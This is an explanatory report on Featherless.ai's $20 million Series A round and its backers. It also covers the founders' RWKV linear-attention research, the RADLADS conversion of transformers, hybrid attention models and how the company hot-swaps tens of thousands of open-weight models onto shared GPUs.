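# Featherless.ai's $20 million Series A, co-led by AMD Ventures and Airbus Ventures

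## What was announced in April 2026, and what does it mean?

Featherless.ai is a San Francisco company that runs AI models for customers over the internet. On 30 April 2026 it announced that it had raised $20 million in a Series A round. AMD Ventures and Airbus Ventures co-led the round, and BMW i Ventures, Kickstart Ventures, Panache Ventures and Wavemaker Ventures also invested. At the time, Featherless hosted more than 30,000 models, most of them made by others. The company said the money would help prevent a few large firms from controlling AI.

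Eugene Cheah, the co-founder and chief executive, said in an interview for Latka's *Featherless AI* in April 2026, shortly before the announcement, that the round had closed "sometime during December". The company therefore had about four months to start spending the money before the press reported the deal. Cheah also said he had some room to accept small further investments in the same round, so $20 million may not be the exact final total.

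### Series A rounds and corporate investors

A startup that cannot yet pay for its growth out of sales usually raises money in stages. At each stage it sells new shares to investors, which leaves earlier owners with a smaller fraction of the company. The first sizeable stage is usually called the seed round, followed by Series A, then Series B. A lead investor normally negotiates the price and terms and puts in one of the largest sums. AMD Ventures and Airbus Ventures shared that role in Featherless.ai's Series A.

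Terms like "seed" and "Series A" indicate the order of a company's funding rounds but very little about their size. Inferact, a startup from the creators of the model-running software vLLM, raised $150 million in its seed round in January 2026 at a valuation of $800 million, according to Cooley's *Inferact Announces $150 Million Seed Financing* (2026). Featherless's $20 million Series A was less than a seventh the size of that seed round.

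At least three of the six backers are corporate venture arms, which are units of operating companies that buy stakes in startups. AMD designs processors, Airbus builds aircraft and BMW builds cars. Such a unit wants its shares to gain value, but it may also want an early look at a technology, a future supplier, or a new customer for its parent's products. BMW Group says BMW i Ventures has backed more than 90 companies since 2011 and cashed out of more than 30 investments. A stake from a corporate arm is weak evidence that the parent will buy the startup's product, and neither Airbus Ventures nor BMW i Ventures announced a purchase by its parent alongside the investment. AMD has closer ties to Featherless, which runs models on AMD's chips and announced a partnership with AMD in the same post.

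### What the company sells

Training an AI model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until it does its job well. Inference means running the trained model to answer requests. Language models read and write text in tokens, units of about three-quarters of an English word, and most companies that sell inference charge by the token.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Hugging Face, the main public website for sharing these models, holds around three million. Running a large model is harder than downloading it. Its weights need to be in the memory of a GPU, the kind of processor most AI models run on, for it to run at a useful speed, and big models don't fit on a single GPU. Cheah told Latka that a model with 200 billion parameters needs at least four H100s, a high-end Nvidia GPU, which together cost about $20 an hour. That matches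 the memory required. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 200 gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80, so three would leave little room for the model to work in. At that price, running four H100s around the clock costs about $14,600 a month, even if nobody sends a request.

Someone therefore has to host the model before most people can use it. According to BetaKit's *Canadian co-founded Featherless AI secures $20 million USD to build open-source AI*, the usual choices are to set up one's own servers or rent from a hyperscaler, one of the giant cloud companies. Another choice is an inference provider such as Featherless, which loads models onto GPUs it controls and sells access to the models. In a later interview, SaaS Club's *Kill your own product when the experiment beats it*, Cheah illustrated the demand with a hobbyist who spends $10,000 on a GPU and adapts a model at home but has no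 practical way to let a friend use it. By his definition, OpenAI is also an inference provider, though for its own models.

Featherless sells mainly serverless inference. Servers do the work, of course, but the provider chooses and manages them, and the customer rents no machine. The customer's software sends a request through an API, an interface by which one program calls on another, and names the model it wants. Featherless then handles the allocation of GPUs, the scaling and the routing, as SiliconANGLE's *Featherless.ai pulls in $20M to scale serverless hosting for open-source AI models* (2026) describes it. Cheah joked to Latka that his average customer does not know what a B200 or an MI325 is. (They are data-centre GPUs from Nvidia and AMD.)

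The company usually calls the models "open-source", as do most press accounts. Strictly, that term also implies open code and training data. Someone who has only the weights can run the model, train it further and move it to another host, but cannot inspect what went into it or rebuild it from scratch. "Open-weight" is the safer description of what Featherless hosts, and the company used that term at the foot of its seed announcement, which described "a continually expanding library of open-weight models". Cheah also told Stan, in *How small can we go?*, that he hopes in future to help provide fully audited models trained on transparent datasets, which suggests that the present catalogue does not already consist of them.

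### The seed round and the investors who came back

Featherless announced a $5 million seed round in March 2025, naming six investors but no lead. Three of the six also invested in the Series A.

| Investor | Seed round, announced March 2025 | Series A, announced April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus Ventures | Investor | Co-lead |
| Kickstart Ventures | Investor | Investor |
| Panache Ventures | Investor | Investor |
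| 500 Global | Investor | Not named |
| HF0 | Investor | Not named |
| Oakseed Ventures | Investor | Not named |
| AMD Ventures | Not named | Co-lead |
| BMW i Ventures | Not named | Investor |
| Wavemaker Ventures | Not named | Investor |

Returning investors are a mildly good sign, because they have watched the company from inside for a year. Airbus Ventures was one of six named investors in the seed round and co-led this one. *Featherless.ai raises USD $20 million to expand open AI* (Salivio, 2026) reproduces a statement in which its representative said that the firm's conviction had "only deepened". The three absences are a much weaker sign, because seed investors keep their shares whether or not they buy more, and some invest only at the start. *Why We Invested in Featherless.ai and the Future of Low-Cost AI Inference* (Sage and Huang, 2026), the BMW i Ventures post, leaves Panache off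 the list of Series A investors. This looks like an oversight, since Featherless names Panache and BetaKit quotes its managing partner on the deal.

The size of the seed round is less certain than the table suggests. Cheah told Latka in 2026 that it was "a small 2 million round", which the team raised for its research before Featherless existed. But Featherless and Airbus Ventures both put the figure at $5 million in March 2025. The company may have raised $2 million early on and later counted it towards the $5 million, in which case it has raised about $25 million in all. If there were two separate rounds, the total is about $27 million. The $5 million figure is better supported, because both companies published it at the time.

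### What the money is for

Featherless listed four uses for the $20 million in its own post. It would expand its model library, so that new models become usable immediately and their makers gain "a direct path to users". It would release an agent runtime, software that lets a model carry out multi-step tasks using other programs. It would lower the cost of inference, partly by fully supporting AMD's hardware and software. It would also expand its enterprise business, with private installations and computing that stays within a chosen region.

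The press listed fewer uses for the money. Tech.eu's *Featherless.ai secures $20M to expand serverless platform for open-source AI* gives three: more infrastructure around the world, a marketplace for specialised open models, and closer integration with a wider range of hardware. SiliconANGLE, BetaKit and Salivio give the same three in nearly the same words, so all four outlets probably worked from one press release and count as a single source.

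The lists in the press version and the company's post overlap most on hardware and cost. The marketplace has no clear counterpart in the post, unless the "direct path" for model makers is a vaguer promise of the same thing. The press version omits the agent runtime and the enterprise work. The post is unclear about whether the runtime has shipped. Featherless describes it as already shipped in one paragraph, but the roadmap further down includes it among the things the money will help the company ship.

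Sage and Huang also list support for embeddings (numerical representations of text that search systems use), vision and speech. This plan is not new, since Featherless promised in March 2025 to use its seed money for all three. By April 2026 it already advertised vision and audio models, so the item may mean adding more such models.

In his interviews, Cheah emphasized computing capacity. Featherless rents most of its GPUs from data centres. He told Latka that before the round closed, users arrived faster than the company could add servers, and that it had slightly more servers than its users needed only afterwards. When Latka asked whether the cost of renting was one reason for raising capital, Cheah agreed and added that investors who make hardware also help the company obtain it during a shortage. Some months later, he told SaaS Club that he would spend the money on access to more models.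 Featherless hosted about 40,000 by then. Neither he nor the company has published a budget that divides the $20 million among these aims.

### What the company did not disclose

Featherless did not publish a valuation, the price investors put on the whole company, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it the investors bought. If they bought a fifth of the shares for $20 million, the company was worth $100 million after the deal, and if they bought a tenth, it was worth $200 million. No public information favours either figure. The announcements also don't say how much each investor contributed or whether any of them took a board seat. A board seat would matter here because AMD Ventures, one of the two lead investors, belongs to a chipmaker, and Featherless advertises itself as neutral between chipmakers.

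Companies of this size commonly don't disclose such figures, though some competitors are more open. Fireworks (2026), a larger inference company, gave both its valuation and its annualised revenue when it announced its Series D round in July.

The Featherless announcement also left out revenue, but Cheah has discussed it in interviews. In April 2026 he confirmed to Latka that the company took in between $250,000 and $500,000 a month, or $3 million to $6 million a year. He later told SaaS Club that the aim was to reach $10 million in annual recurring revenue (usually the current month's subscription revenue times twelve) by the end of 2026. Revenue would have to grow roughly 7% to 16% every month from the April range to reach that target.

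Featherless claims a much faster rate in its documentation, which puts growth in recurring revenue at 30% a month but does not say how much revenue it has. Eight months at that rate would raise even the bottom of the April range to about $24 million a year, far above the company's own target. The claim is probably old. Featherless last edited the page in September 2026, but the text still describes Claude 4 and GPT-4o as leading models, which dates it to 2025.

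These revenue figures all come from the company, and no audited accounts are public. Some second-hand figures are wrong. The summary panel above Latka's interview lists $250,000 as revenue for all of 2026 and $2 million as total funding, but Cheah contradicts both in the interview itself.

### Founding year, name and location

Featherless says in its company history that Cheah, Harrison Vanderbyl (now chief technology officer) and Wesley George (now chief operating officer) founded it in 2023 as Recursal.AI, but SiliconANGLE and Latka both give 2024 as the founding year. Independent evidence supports the earlier date, since the company's old Hugging Face account, *recursal*, holds models last updated in November 2023. All three founders came from RWKV, an open-source project that develops an alternative to the standard design of language models.

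The product began in 2024. Recursal ran a service on which customers adapted and used the team's own RWKV models. Cheah told SaaS Club that the team then experimented with offering other people's models under a separate brand, and over the launch weekend this earned more than the main platform. The founders rebuilt the company around it. Cheah is imprecise about dates in that interview and places the launch about a year earlier, but Product Hunt's *Featherless AI* (2024), a listing on a site where startups present new products, gives the date as 24 June 2024.

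The date of the company's name change is less certain. Featherless gives 2024, whereas *The Next Unicorns*, a conference page (Rodriguez, Cheah and colleagues, 2025), gives 2025. Cheah still credited "the team here from Recursal.AI" in his Product Hunt launch post, so the old name was in use in June 2024. The seed announcement in March 2025 used only the new name. The change happened between those dates, which fits either year, but the company's own date of 2024 is more likely.

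Featherless gives its headquarters as 717 Market Street, San Francisco, with satellite offices in Toronto, Singapore and Europe. BetaKit and Salivio also place the company in San Francisco, and Cheah lives there. Halder, in *Startup News Today*, calls it both "Singapore-based" and "Singapore-co-founded"; the second is probably the right description. Most of the roughly 30 staff work remotely, George from Toronto and Vanderbyl from Australia. The 2025 seed release is datelined Menlo Park, California, because Airbus Ventures issued it there.

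## What did the founders' research achieve?

Before Featherless hosted other people's models, its founders worked on making language models cheaper to run. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which compare each new token with every earlier one, so long texts are slow and expensive to process. The three founders came from RWKV, an open-source project whose design replaces those comparisons with a summary that stays the same size as the text grows. RWKV stands for Receptance Weighted Key Value, after quantities in its formula.

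### Who created RWKV?

According to the LF AI & Data Foundation (2023), the Linux Foundation's branch for AI projects, RWKV began as a community project at EleutherAI, a volunteer research group. It was led by Bo Peng, who is not a founder of Featherless. Stability AI sponsored the computing for the first models, and the project joined the Linux Foundation in September 2023. *RWKV* (Peng, Alcaide and colleagues, 2023), the paper that first described the design, had 35 authors, none of whom was a Featherless founder. Featherless's statement in its funding announcement that "our team created RWKV" is therefore too strong. Tech.eu repeated the claim about the founding team, and SiliconANGLE called Cheah "one of the creators".

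The founders' contributions came later, and much of their visible work is software. Cheah, who had earlier co-founded the software-testing company Uilicious, is a co-author of *Eagle and Finch* (Peng, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024), which presented the fifth and sixth versions of the design. A GitHub profile that appears to be his, PicoCreator, lists a package for running RWKV models from JavaScript programs. Vanderbyl wrote *RWKV Cuda*, a program for running the fourth version quickly on Nvidia and AMD GPUs. He published it under the name harrisonvanderbyl and has since abandoned it in favour of newer programs. George's part is the hardest to trace. The company calls him a co-lead of the project, but neither he nor Vanderbyl is an author of the project's main papers from 2023, 2024 and 2025.

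Featherless's *About Us* page more modestly says that the founders "co-led" RWKV, which fits the evidence better. The company's wider team also has a fair claim to part of the current design. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) presented the seventh version in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*. Three of the paper's authors listed Recursal AI, Featherless's former name, as an affiliation, and one of them, Daniel Goldstein, shares first authorship with Peng.

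RWKV has spread further than most academic alternatives to the transformer. The first *RWKV* paper came with models of up to 14 billion parameters, and the RWKV project describes itself on its blog as the first open-source AI model to join the Linux Foundation. According to the title of a 2024 post in RWKV's *Sitemap*, the project's software is "shipping to 1.5 billion systems worldwide", and a copy of the project's introduction on Ecosyste.ms specifies Windows and Office. Both are the project's own statements about software that can run an RWKV model, and they don't show how many people use one.

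### Why long texts are expensive for a transformer

A transformer processes text through a stack of layers. In each attention layer, it turns every token into three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. The query works like a search term, the key like a label, and the value like the content filed under that label.

To process a new token, the layer multiplies the token's query by the key of each token so far, which gives a score for each one. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The layer's output is the average of all the values, using those weights. As Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, write it, the output for token t is

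oₜ = Σᵢ exp(qₜ·kᵢ / √d) vᵢ ÷ Σⱼ exp(qₜ·kⱼ / √d)

where q, k and v are the query, key and value, d is the number of entries in each, and both sums run over all tokens up to t.

The thousandth token therefore needs a thousand comparisons, and a whole text of n tokens needs 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2. That is about 500,000 comparisons for a text of 1,000 tokens and about 50 million for one of 10,000. A text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons, which is why people call attention quadratic.

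Memory use also grows, though more slowly. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so the model stores them in a key-value (KV) cache instead of recomputing them at each step. Each new token adds an entry to the cache in every layer.

This adds up quickly in Qwen2.5-72B, a transformer with 72 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. For each token, each of its 80 layers stores a key and a value for each of 8 attention heads (separate attention calculations that run side by side). Each key or value has 128 numbers, with two bytes per number. One token therefore takes up 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or 320 KB, and a conversation of 32,768 tokens, about 25,000 words, takes up 10.7 GB. Each simultaneous conversation needs its own cache, so 32 of that length need 344 GB, which is more than four H100s can hold, before loading the model itself.

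The rest of the model does the same amount of computation for each token regardless of the length of the text. When the text is short, attention accounts for little of the total. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026), citing earlier work, says that more efficient forms of attention become faster at about 8,000 tokens.

### How RWKV keeps its memory the same size

The exponential in the formula above is what forces a transformer to keep every key. It combines a query with a key in a way that nobody can separate afterwards, so the model cannot add up the past until it knows the query. Linear attention removes this obstacle. It replaces exp(q·k / √d) with φ(q)·φ(k), where φ is a function applied to the query and the key separately. If one also drops the division, the query comes outside the sum:

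oₜ = (Σᵢ vᵢ φ(kᵢ)ᵀ) φ(qₜ)

The part in brackets is a single matrix that does not depend on the query. The model can add each new token to this matrix, called the state, and then throw away the token's key and value. The work per token and the memory stay constant, so the total work grows in proportion to the text's length.

The simple version has a serious flaw, because it only ever adds. As the text gets longer, old and new content pile up in the same matrix and the model finds it harder to retrieve any one item. Later versions of RWKV let old content fade, but fading is imprecise, because it weakens things the model still needs along with those it doesn't. RWKV-7 can also erase the content stored under a particular key. The state starts at zero, and the model updates it after each token as follows:

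Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ (diag(wₜ) − κ̂ₜᵀ (aₜ ⊙ κ̂ₜ)) + vₜᵀ k̃ₜ

- Sₜ is the state after token t, and Sₜ₋₁ is the state before it. In RWKV-7 it is a 64 × 64 matrix for each head.
- wₜ is the decay, a row of 64 numbers between about 0.55 and 1 that sets how fast each column of the state fades. diag(wₜ) is the matrix with those numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
- κ̂ₜ is the removal key, scaled to length one, which picks out the stored content to erase.
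- aₜ is a row of 64 numbers between 0 and 1 that sets how much to erase in each column. The paper calls it the in-context learning rate.
- vₜ is the value, the new content to store.
- k̃ₜ is the replacement key, the label under which the model stores it.
- ⊙ multiplies two rows entry by entry, and ᵀ turns a row into a column, so that vₜᵀ k̃ₜ is a full 64 × 64 matrix.

The model computes all five rows again for each token. If nothing fades (every entry of wₜ is 1), erasure is complete (every entry of aₜ is 1), and the removal and replacement keys are the same, the first term deletes what the state held under that key and the second writes the new value in its place. In this case, if a text gives a meeting as Tuesday and later moves it to Thursday, a lookup after the change returns Thursday, while simple linear attention would return a mixture of the two. To look something up, the model multiplies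 the state by another row, the receptance, which has the same function as a transformer's query.

Peng and colleagues prove that this ability to overwrite lets a single RWKV-7 layer follow a series of reorderings of five objects, however long, and give the final order. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot do this.

The results are good for small models. The largest RWKV-7 model, with 2.9 billion parameters, averaged 71.5% on nine English-language tests, against 71.4% for the similarly sized transformer Qwen2.5-3B, despite training on 5.6 trillion tokens to Qwen's 18 trillion. It was well behind on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, scoring 55.0% against 65.7%. The project didn't have the money to train a 72-billion-parameter model from scratch and find out whether the design would keep up at that size.

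### Converting transformers instead of training from scratch

In *RADLADS* (2025), Goldstein, Alcaide and two colleagues, including Cheah, presented a way to avoid the expense. Their method takes a transformer that someone else has already trained, replaces its attention layers with RWKV layers, and briefly trains the result to behave like the original. They reasoned that most of a model's knowledge sits outside the attention layers, so it should survive the replacement.

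The converted model starts as a copy of the original and takes over its attention weights wherever the new layers have an equivalent. Training then has three steps:

1. Each new layer learns to reproduce the output of the attention layer it replaces, using 100 million tokens of text in short passages.
2. The whole converted model learns to give the same probabilities for the next token as the original, using a few hundred million tokens more.
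3. The model trains by itself on passages of 16,384 tokens, so that it learns to use longer texts. A later variant uses longer passages in the second step and mostly avoids the need for a third.

The whole process takes 350 to 700 million tokens, less than 0.005% of what the original models needed. Goldstein and colleagues put the cost for the 72-billion-parameter model at less than $2,000. Their timings add up to about 67 hours on eight AMD MI300X GPUs, or 540 GPU-hours, which implies a plausible rental price of at most $3.70 per GPU-hour. The cost covers one successful run and excludes salaries, failed experiments and Alibaba's far larger bill for training the original. AMD and TensorWave, a cloud company that rents out AMD's chips, sponsored the initial computing about a year before AMD's investment became public.

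The team named the converted models QRWKV, for Qwen with RWKV attention. They use much less memory than the originals in long conversations. If QRWKV6-72B keeps the original's 64 heads in each of its 80 layers, each head with a 128 × 128 state, it stores about 84 million numbers (80 × 64 × 128 × 128). At two bytes each, they take up 168 MB regardless of the conversation's length. The original transformer's cache is 64 times as big at 32,768 tokens. The two are the same size at 512 tokens, and below that the transformer needs less memory.

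The memory saving also makes the model faster. On one H100 with 32 simultaneous requests, each with 6,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, a converted 32-billion-parameter model took 230 seconds, while a Qwen transformer of the same size took 783. With 8,000 input tokens and 256 output tokens, the times were closer, at 87 and 140 seconds.

How much ability the models lose depends heavily on the test. The scores below are percentages from Goldstein and colleagues.

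| Test | Model | Original | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (resolving ambiguous pronouns) | Qwen2.5-72B | 76.3 | 79.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | Qwen2.5-72B | 63.2 | 63.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | Qwen2.5-72B | 87.4 | 85.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | Qwen2.5-72B | 83.4 | 77.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Qwen2.5-7B | 85.9 | 61.4 |
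| HumanEval (writing short programs) | Qwen2.5-7B | 79.9 | 50.0 |
| RULER (finding and using facts in 16,384 tokens) | Qwen2.5-7B | 69.7 | 16.5 |
| Minerva Math (answers of up to 2,048 tokens) | Qwen3-8B | 59.9 | 27.6 |

The first four tests use short multiple-choice questions, and the converted models lose little accuracy on them. The losses are severe on the other tests, which require the model to write out a solution or search a long text. These harder tests cover only the smaller models, so the 72-billion-parameter version may have lost less accuracy. On Minerva, the original model improved from 41% to 60% when it could write answers twice as long, while the converted model improved only from 26% to 28%, apparently because it could not make much use of its own earlier working.

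The speed advantage of linear attention begins at around 8,000 tokens, but a converted 7-billion-parameter model could reliably find a phrase hidden in filler text only up to about that length. The original model was still reliable at 34,000 tokens. The conversion therefore saves the most time on long texts, which the converted model handles worst.

Featherless claims that its research cut the cost of validating a new model design from $5 million to $50,000. The lower figure is consistent with the paper, since $50,000 would pay for 25 conversions at $2,000 each, enough to try a design several times at full size. The $5 million is presumably the cost of training a large model from scratch, which would test more. A conversion shows only whether a new kind of layer can imitate attention in a model that already works, not whether a model built from such layers would learn well from the beginning.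 The results can differ, as Goldstein and colleagues found that some components that seem important in ordinary training made little or no difference in conversion. The claim is fair if "validating" means cheaply screening ideas before further testing.

### The problem of exact recall, and the hybrid answer

The losses on long texts occur because a state of fixed size can hold only so much, while a transformer keeps the key and value of every token and can go back to any of them. Peng and colleagues measured this limit by testing how well small RWKV-7 models memorised pairs of items within a sequence of 2,048 tokens. With 256 pairs, a model whose state held 8,192 numbers recalled 73% of them. A model with a state twice as large recalled 95%, and one with a state eight times as large recalled more than 99%. Whatever the size of the state, some texts will contain too many details to fit.

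Raje and colleagues, who are outside the company, found much worse results for one of its converted models. They hid facts in texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens and asked models to retrieve them. Qwen2.5-7B found all of them, while QRWKV6-7B, which was converted from it, averaged 0.1%. On mathematics, the converted model scored 10.6% and the original scored 49.0%. Raje and colleagues were presenting a rival method, and the near-zero retrieval score even on the shortest texts may partly reflect how they ran the test, since the newer QRWKV7 did better in the company's own measurements. However, those measurements also showed conversion reducing performance.

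Their explanation is that earlier conversion methods, including RADLADS, train the model only on text from a fixed collection. In use, the model continues its own text, and each mistake it makes alters the state it uses for every later prediction. They instead have the converted model write its own passages during training while the original model scores each token. They also let the converted model keep a quarter of its full attention layers. With both changes, two small converted models matched their originals on retrieval at up to 32,000 tokens and kept 83% and 93% of the originals' mathematics scores.

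Developers now usually address the recall problem by keeping some full attention. A hybrid model places a few full attention layers, which can look up exact details, among linear layers, which need less memory and computation. If Qwen2.5-72B kept 20 of its 80 attention layers and converted the rest, it would need about 2.8 GB for a conversation of 32,768 tokens, compared with 10.7 GB for the transformer and 0.17 GB for the pure RWKV version. The cache would still grow with the text, but at a quarter of the transformer's rate.

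In 2025, Moonshot AI released Kimi Linear and Alibaba released Qwen3-Next. Both Chinese models are hybrids with three linear attention layers for each full attention layer. According to the survey *KV Cache Optimization Strategies for Scalable and Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), Kimi Linear outperforms full attention but still needs some full attention layers to pass information across the whole text. Developers then used this approach in some of the strongest open-weight models. *Empowering Hybrid Attention Models on NPUs* (2026) lists Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3, which use the same three-to-one ratio, and GLM-5.3-Flash, which also has linear layers.

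Cache memory use has fallen sharply since Qwen2.5. Kimi K3's cache takes up 27,648 bytes per token at 16-bit precision, according to *NVFP4-MLA* (2026), about a twelfth of the 327,680 in the example above. Its linear layers add a fixed amount. Only part of the saving comes from linear attention. Kimi K3 also compresses the keys and values it keeps, a technique that brought DeepSeek-R1, which has no linear layers, down to 70,272 bytes per token.

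Other developers are trying to solve the problem without linear attention. According to the *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1 uses sparse attention, reading only selected parts of a compressed cache. *Key-Value Means* (2026) proposes a compressed memory that can grow, a compromise between a full cache and a fixed-size state. It is not yet clear which approach will prevail.

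The founders backed linear attention when few large companies did, and leading developers now use it, though not in the form of RWKV. Qwen3.5 uses a layer called Gated DeltaNet, and Kimi K3 uses Kimi Delta Attention. Gated DeltaNet is closely related to RWKV-7, but uses single numbers for the decay and the amount to erase where RWKV-7 uses rows of numbers. Peng and colleagues describe it as concurrent work, so neither team can claim to have inspired the other. Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 are also hybrids, which keep some of the attention that RWKV was meant to do without. Goldstein and Cheah were open to this approach, having published their own hybrid, GoldFinch, in 2024, and *RADLADS* lists conversion to hybrids as future work.

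### Cheah's case for better design over size

Cheah draws a broader conclusion from this research. He told Stan that artificial general intelligence is "fundamentally an architectural search problem" and that the world may already have enough GPUs to run it. In his view, the industry found one design that worked and stopped looking, as if engineers had invented the steam engine and then tried to make it do everything. He objects most to attention because the computation it requires grows with the square of the input length. He said a human brain that scaled that way would have exploded by the age of ten.

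The comparison with the brain is a reasonable argument that intelligence does not require computation that grows quadratically with input length. It offers little evidence about how large a model has to be, but Cheah expects models of 200 million parameters, small enough for a laptop, to learn from an ordinary person's corrections. He thinks this kind of reliability matters more to businesses than greater intelligence.

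RWKV has already trained a model of almost that size. The smallest RWKV-7 model, with 190 million parameters, scored 25.4% on MMLU, where guessing among the four options gives 25%. The version with 2.9 billion parameters and the same design scored 55.0%, although it had also trained on more text. This shows that the present design gains a great deal from size, but it doesn't refute Cheah, who is describing a future design. A small model that can learn and look things up might not need to memorise exam answers. The QRWKV models don't support his view either, because they inherited their abilities from large transformers that Alibaba had trained at great expense.

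### What the research contributes to the service

The research has visibly affected at least one part of Featherless's service, the limit on how much a customer can run at once. The company measures this in concurrent units, and each request occupies between one and four of them while it runs. Its published table assigns four units to Qwen 2 72B, a transformer, and one to QRWKV-72B, the converted model. A customer with four units can therefore run one request at a time on Qwen or four on QRWKV. The two models' weights take up about the same amount of memory, so the difference probably reflects the smaller and more predictable memory that each conversation needs on QRWKV-72B. However, Featherless sets these numbers itself and may also be using them to attract users to its own model.

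RWKV models are a tiny part of the service. Cheah told Stan that the company has two parts, an infrastructure business and a research effort on new designs, and nearly all of the roughly 40,000 models the infrastructure business hosts are still transformers made by other people. RWKV doesn't reduce the cost of running those. Featherless instead depends on moving them in and out of GPU memory quickly enough that thousands of rarely used models can share the same machines.

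## How can one service offer tens of thousands of models?

Most inference providers reserve GPUs for each model they offer and keep its weights in memory all the time. This works well for a popular model because steady requests keep the GPUs busy. But a model that gets a few requests a day takes up just as much memory, and its GPUs cost the same when idle.

*Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li et al., 2025) measured this waste at Alibaba Cloud, which hosts models for its customers. Of 779 models, the least-used 94.1% received 1.35% of the requests but occupied 17.7% of about 30,000 GPUs. Each of those more than 5,000 GPUs handled fewer than 0.2 requests a second, while a busy GPU can handle several.

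Reserving a GPU for every model in Featherless's catalogue would be impractical. At the $5 an hour that Cheah mentioned to Latka, GPUs for 30,000 models would cost about $1.3 billion a year. Entrepreneur Loop's *Featherless AI Funding* (2026) quotes George making the same point; he says that most providers offer only 50 to 100 models.

Cheah told Latka that fewer than 100 models account for half of Featherless's workload, so the less popular models in its catalogue account for the other half. At Alibaba, the less popular models got almost no use. If Cheah's figure is right, Featherless has an unusual mix of customers, probably because anyone who wants a popular model can get it from many other companies.

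### How hot-swapping works

Featherless shares its GPUs among models by hot-swapping. It keeps the catalogue in storage and copies a model into GPU memory when someone requests it, replacing one that nobody is using. Around the launch in June 2024, Cheah (as pico_creator) described the first version in a *Show HN* post on Hacker News, a forum for programmers. He compared it to shared web hosting, in which many small sites run on one server.

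The copying had to be fast, since a GPU does no useful work until the model's weights are loaded. The team set up a high-speed storage cluster and found a GPU supplier that had a very fast network and would let the team rent more or fewer machines as demand changed. It then wrote its own software to stream weights from storage directly into GPU memory.

Each server in that version held one model at a time, so Featherless also needed a way to decide which server should hold which model. The routing works roughly like this:

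1. A request arrives and names a model. If a server already holds that model, the request goes there.
2. If no server holds it, a free server loads it in place of its previous model.
3. Later requests for the same model go to the same server until it reaches its limit.
4. Beyond that limit, more servers load copies of the model and share the requests.
5. When demand falls, the router stops spreading the requests out, which frees some of the servers for other models.

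Sending requests for one model to the same server saves a lot of work. To produce a token, a GPU has to read the model's weights from memory. If 20 people are using the same model, the GPU can batch their requests and read the weights once for all 20. It can't batch requests for different models, so 20 people using 20 different models need 20 separate reads and 19 model swaps.

### Why the models have to look alike

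The first version supported only models built on RWKV or on Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. Cheah said that the team had to rewrite much of its loading code for each new architecture and began with Llama because it was the most popular on Hugging Face.

Featherless' documentation page *Models & Model Compatibility* now lists about 200 model classes, each a particular architecture at a particular size. Most of the tens of thousands of models in the catalogue are fine-tunes, made by further training an existing model from one of these classes for a particular language, subject or style. With 40,000 models, each class would have about 200 on average.

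A fine-tune must also have exactly the same shape as its base model, meaning that its weights can differ but must fill tables of the same dimensions. Featherless does not explain this rule, but published measurements suggest a good reason for it. In *Engine-Agnostic Model Hot-Swapping for Cost-Effective LLM Inference* (Stoyanov, Spišaková and colleagues, 2025), the program vLLM took 82 seconds to prepare a 14-billion-parameter model on an H100. Loading the weights took only 5 of those seconds, while compiling code for the model took 43 and recording the sequence of GPU operations for faster replay took 21.

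Fast storage alone would therefore have saved little time. But the compiled code and the recorded operations depend mainly on a model's shape. A server that has prepared them for one fine-tune of Llama 3.1 8B could reuse them when a customer requests another, replacing only the weights. If Featherless does this, its supported classes are the shapes it has prepared in advance.

Featherless also makes the models smaller. It requires weights in a 16-bit format, which takes two bytes per parameter, and converts them to FP8, which takes one. A model with 70 billion parameters shrinks from 140 GB to 70 GB, so it needs half the GPU memory and takes half as long to copy there. Models with fewer than 5 billion parameters stay at 16 bits. An 8-bit number can have at most 256 values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number, so Featherless has to round every weight it converts. This can make the model's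 answers slightly worse. Featherless calls this a trade-off between quality and speed but gives no figure for the loss in quality.

### How long does a model take to load?

The company has given several figures, which differ by a factor of more than 20. The lowest comes from Featherless (2025), a post about its arrival on Hugging Face, and the highest from Cheah's interview with Latka.

| Date | Claimed loading time | Where |
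|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | "Seconds" in one sentence, "subseconds" in another | Cheah's Hacker News post |
| March 2025 | Under 5 seconds, against 30 minutes on a standard GPU | Seed announcement |
| June 2025 | Under 250 milliseconds on average | Hugging Face announcement |
| April 2026 | 5 to 10 seconds, or up to 30 for especially large models | Interview with Latka |

Dividing a model's size by its loading time gives the required data transfer speed. The table below lists that speed for three models in FP8.

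| Model | Loaded in 250 milliseconds | Loaded in 5 seconds | Loaded in 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters (8 GB) | 32 GB/s | 1.6 GB/s | 0.3 GB/s |
| 70 billion parameters (70 GB) | 280 GB/s | 14 GB/s | 2.3 GB/s |
| DeepSeek 3.1, 685 billion parameters (685 GB) | 2,740 GB/s | 137 GB/s | 23 GB/s |

Weights normally reach a GPU over a PCIe connection. In an H100 server, PCIe 5.0 carries about 64 GB/s to each GPU. One link could easily load a 70-billion-parameter model in 5 seconds, but not in 250 milliseconds. To load it that fast, the server would have to split the model across several GPUs, each with its own link. With eight GPUs, each would receive 8.75 GB at 35 GB/s, which is possible. The storage network would then have to deliver 280 GB/s to a single server, unless the model was already in that server's main memory. If Featherless stores the 16-bit files and converts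 them as the model starts, as its documentation suggests, storage would have to supply twice as much data.

Real systems also fall well short of these limits. Xiang and colleagues loaded a 13-billion-parameter model over the previous version of PCIe, which can carry 32 GB/s, but with standard software the model loaded at only 2.83 GB/s. At that speed, a 70 GB model would take 25 seconds to reach one GPU.

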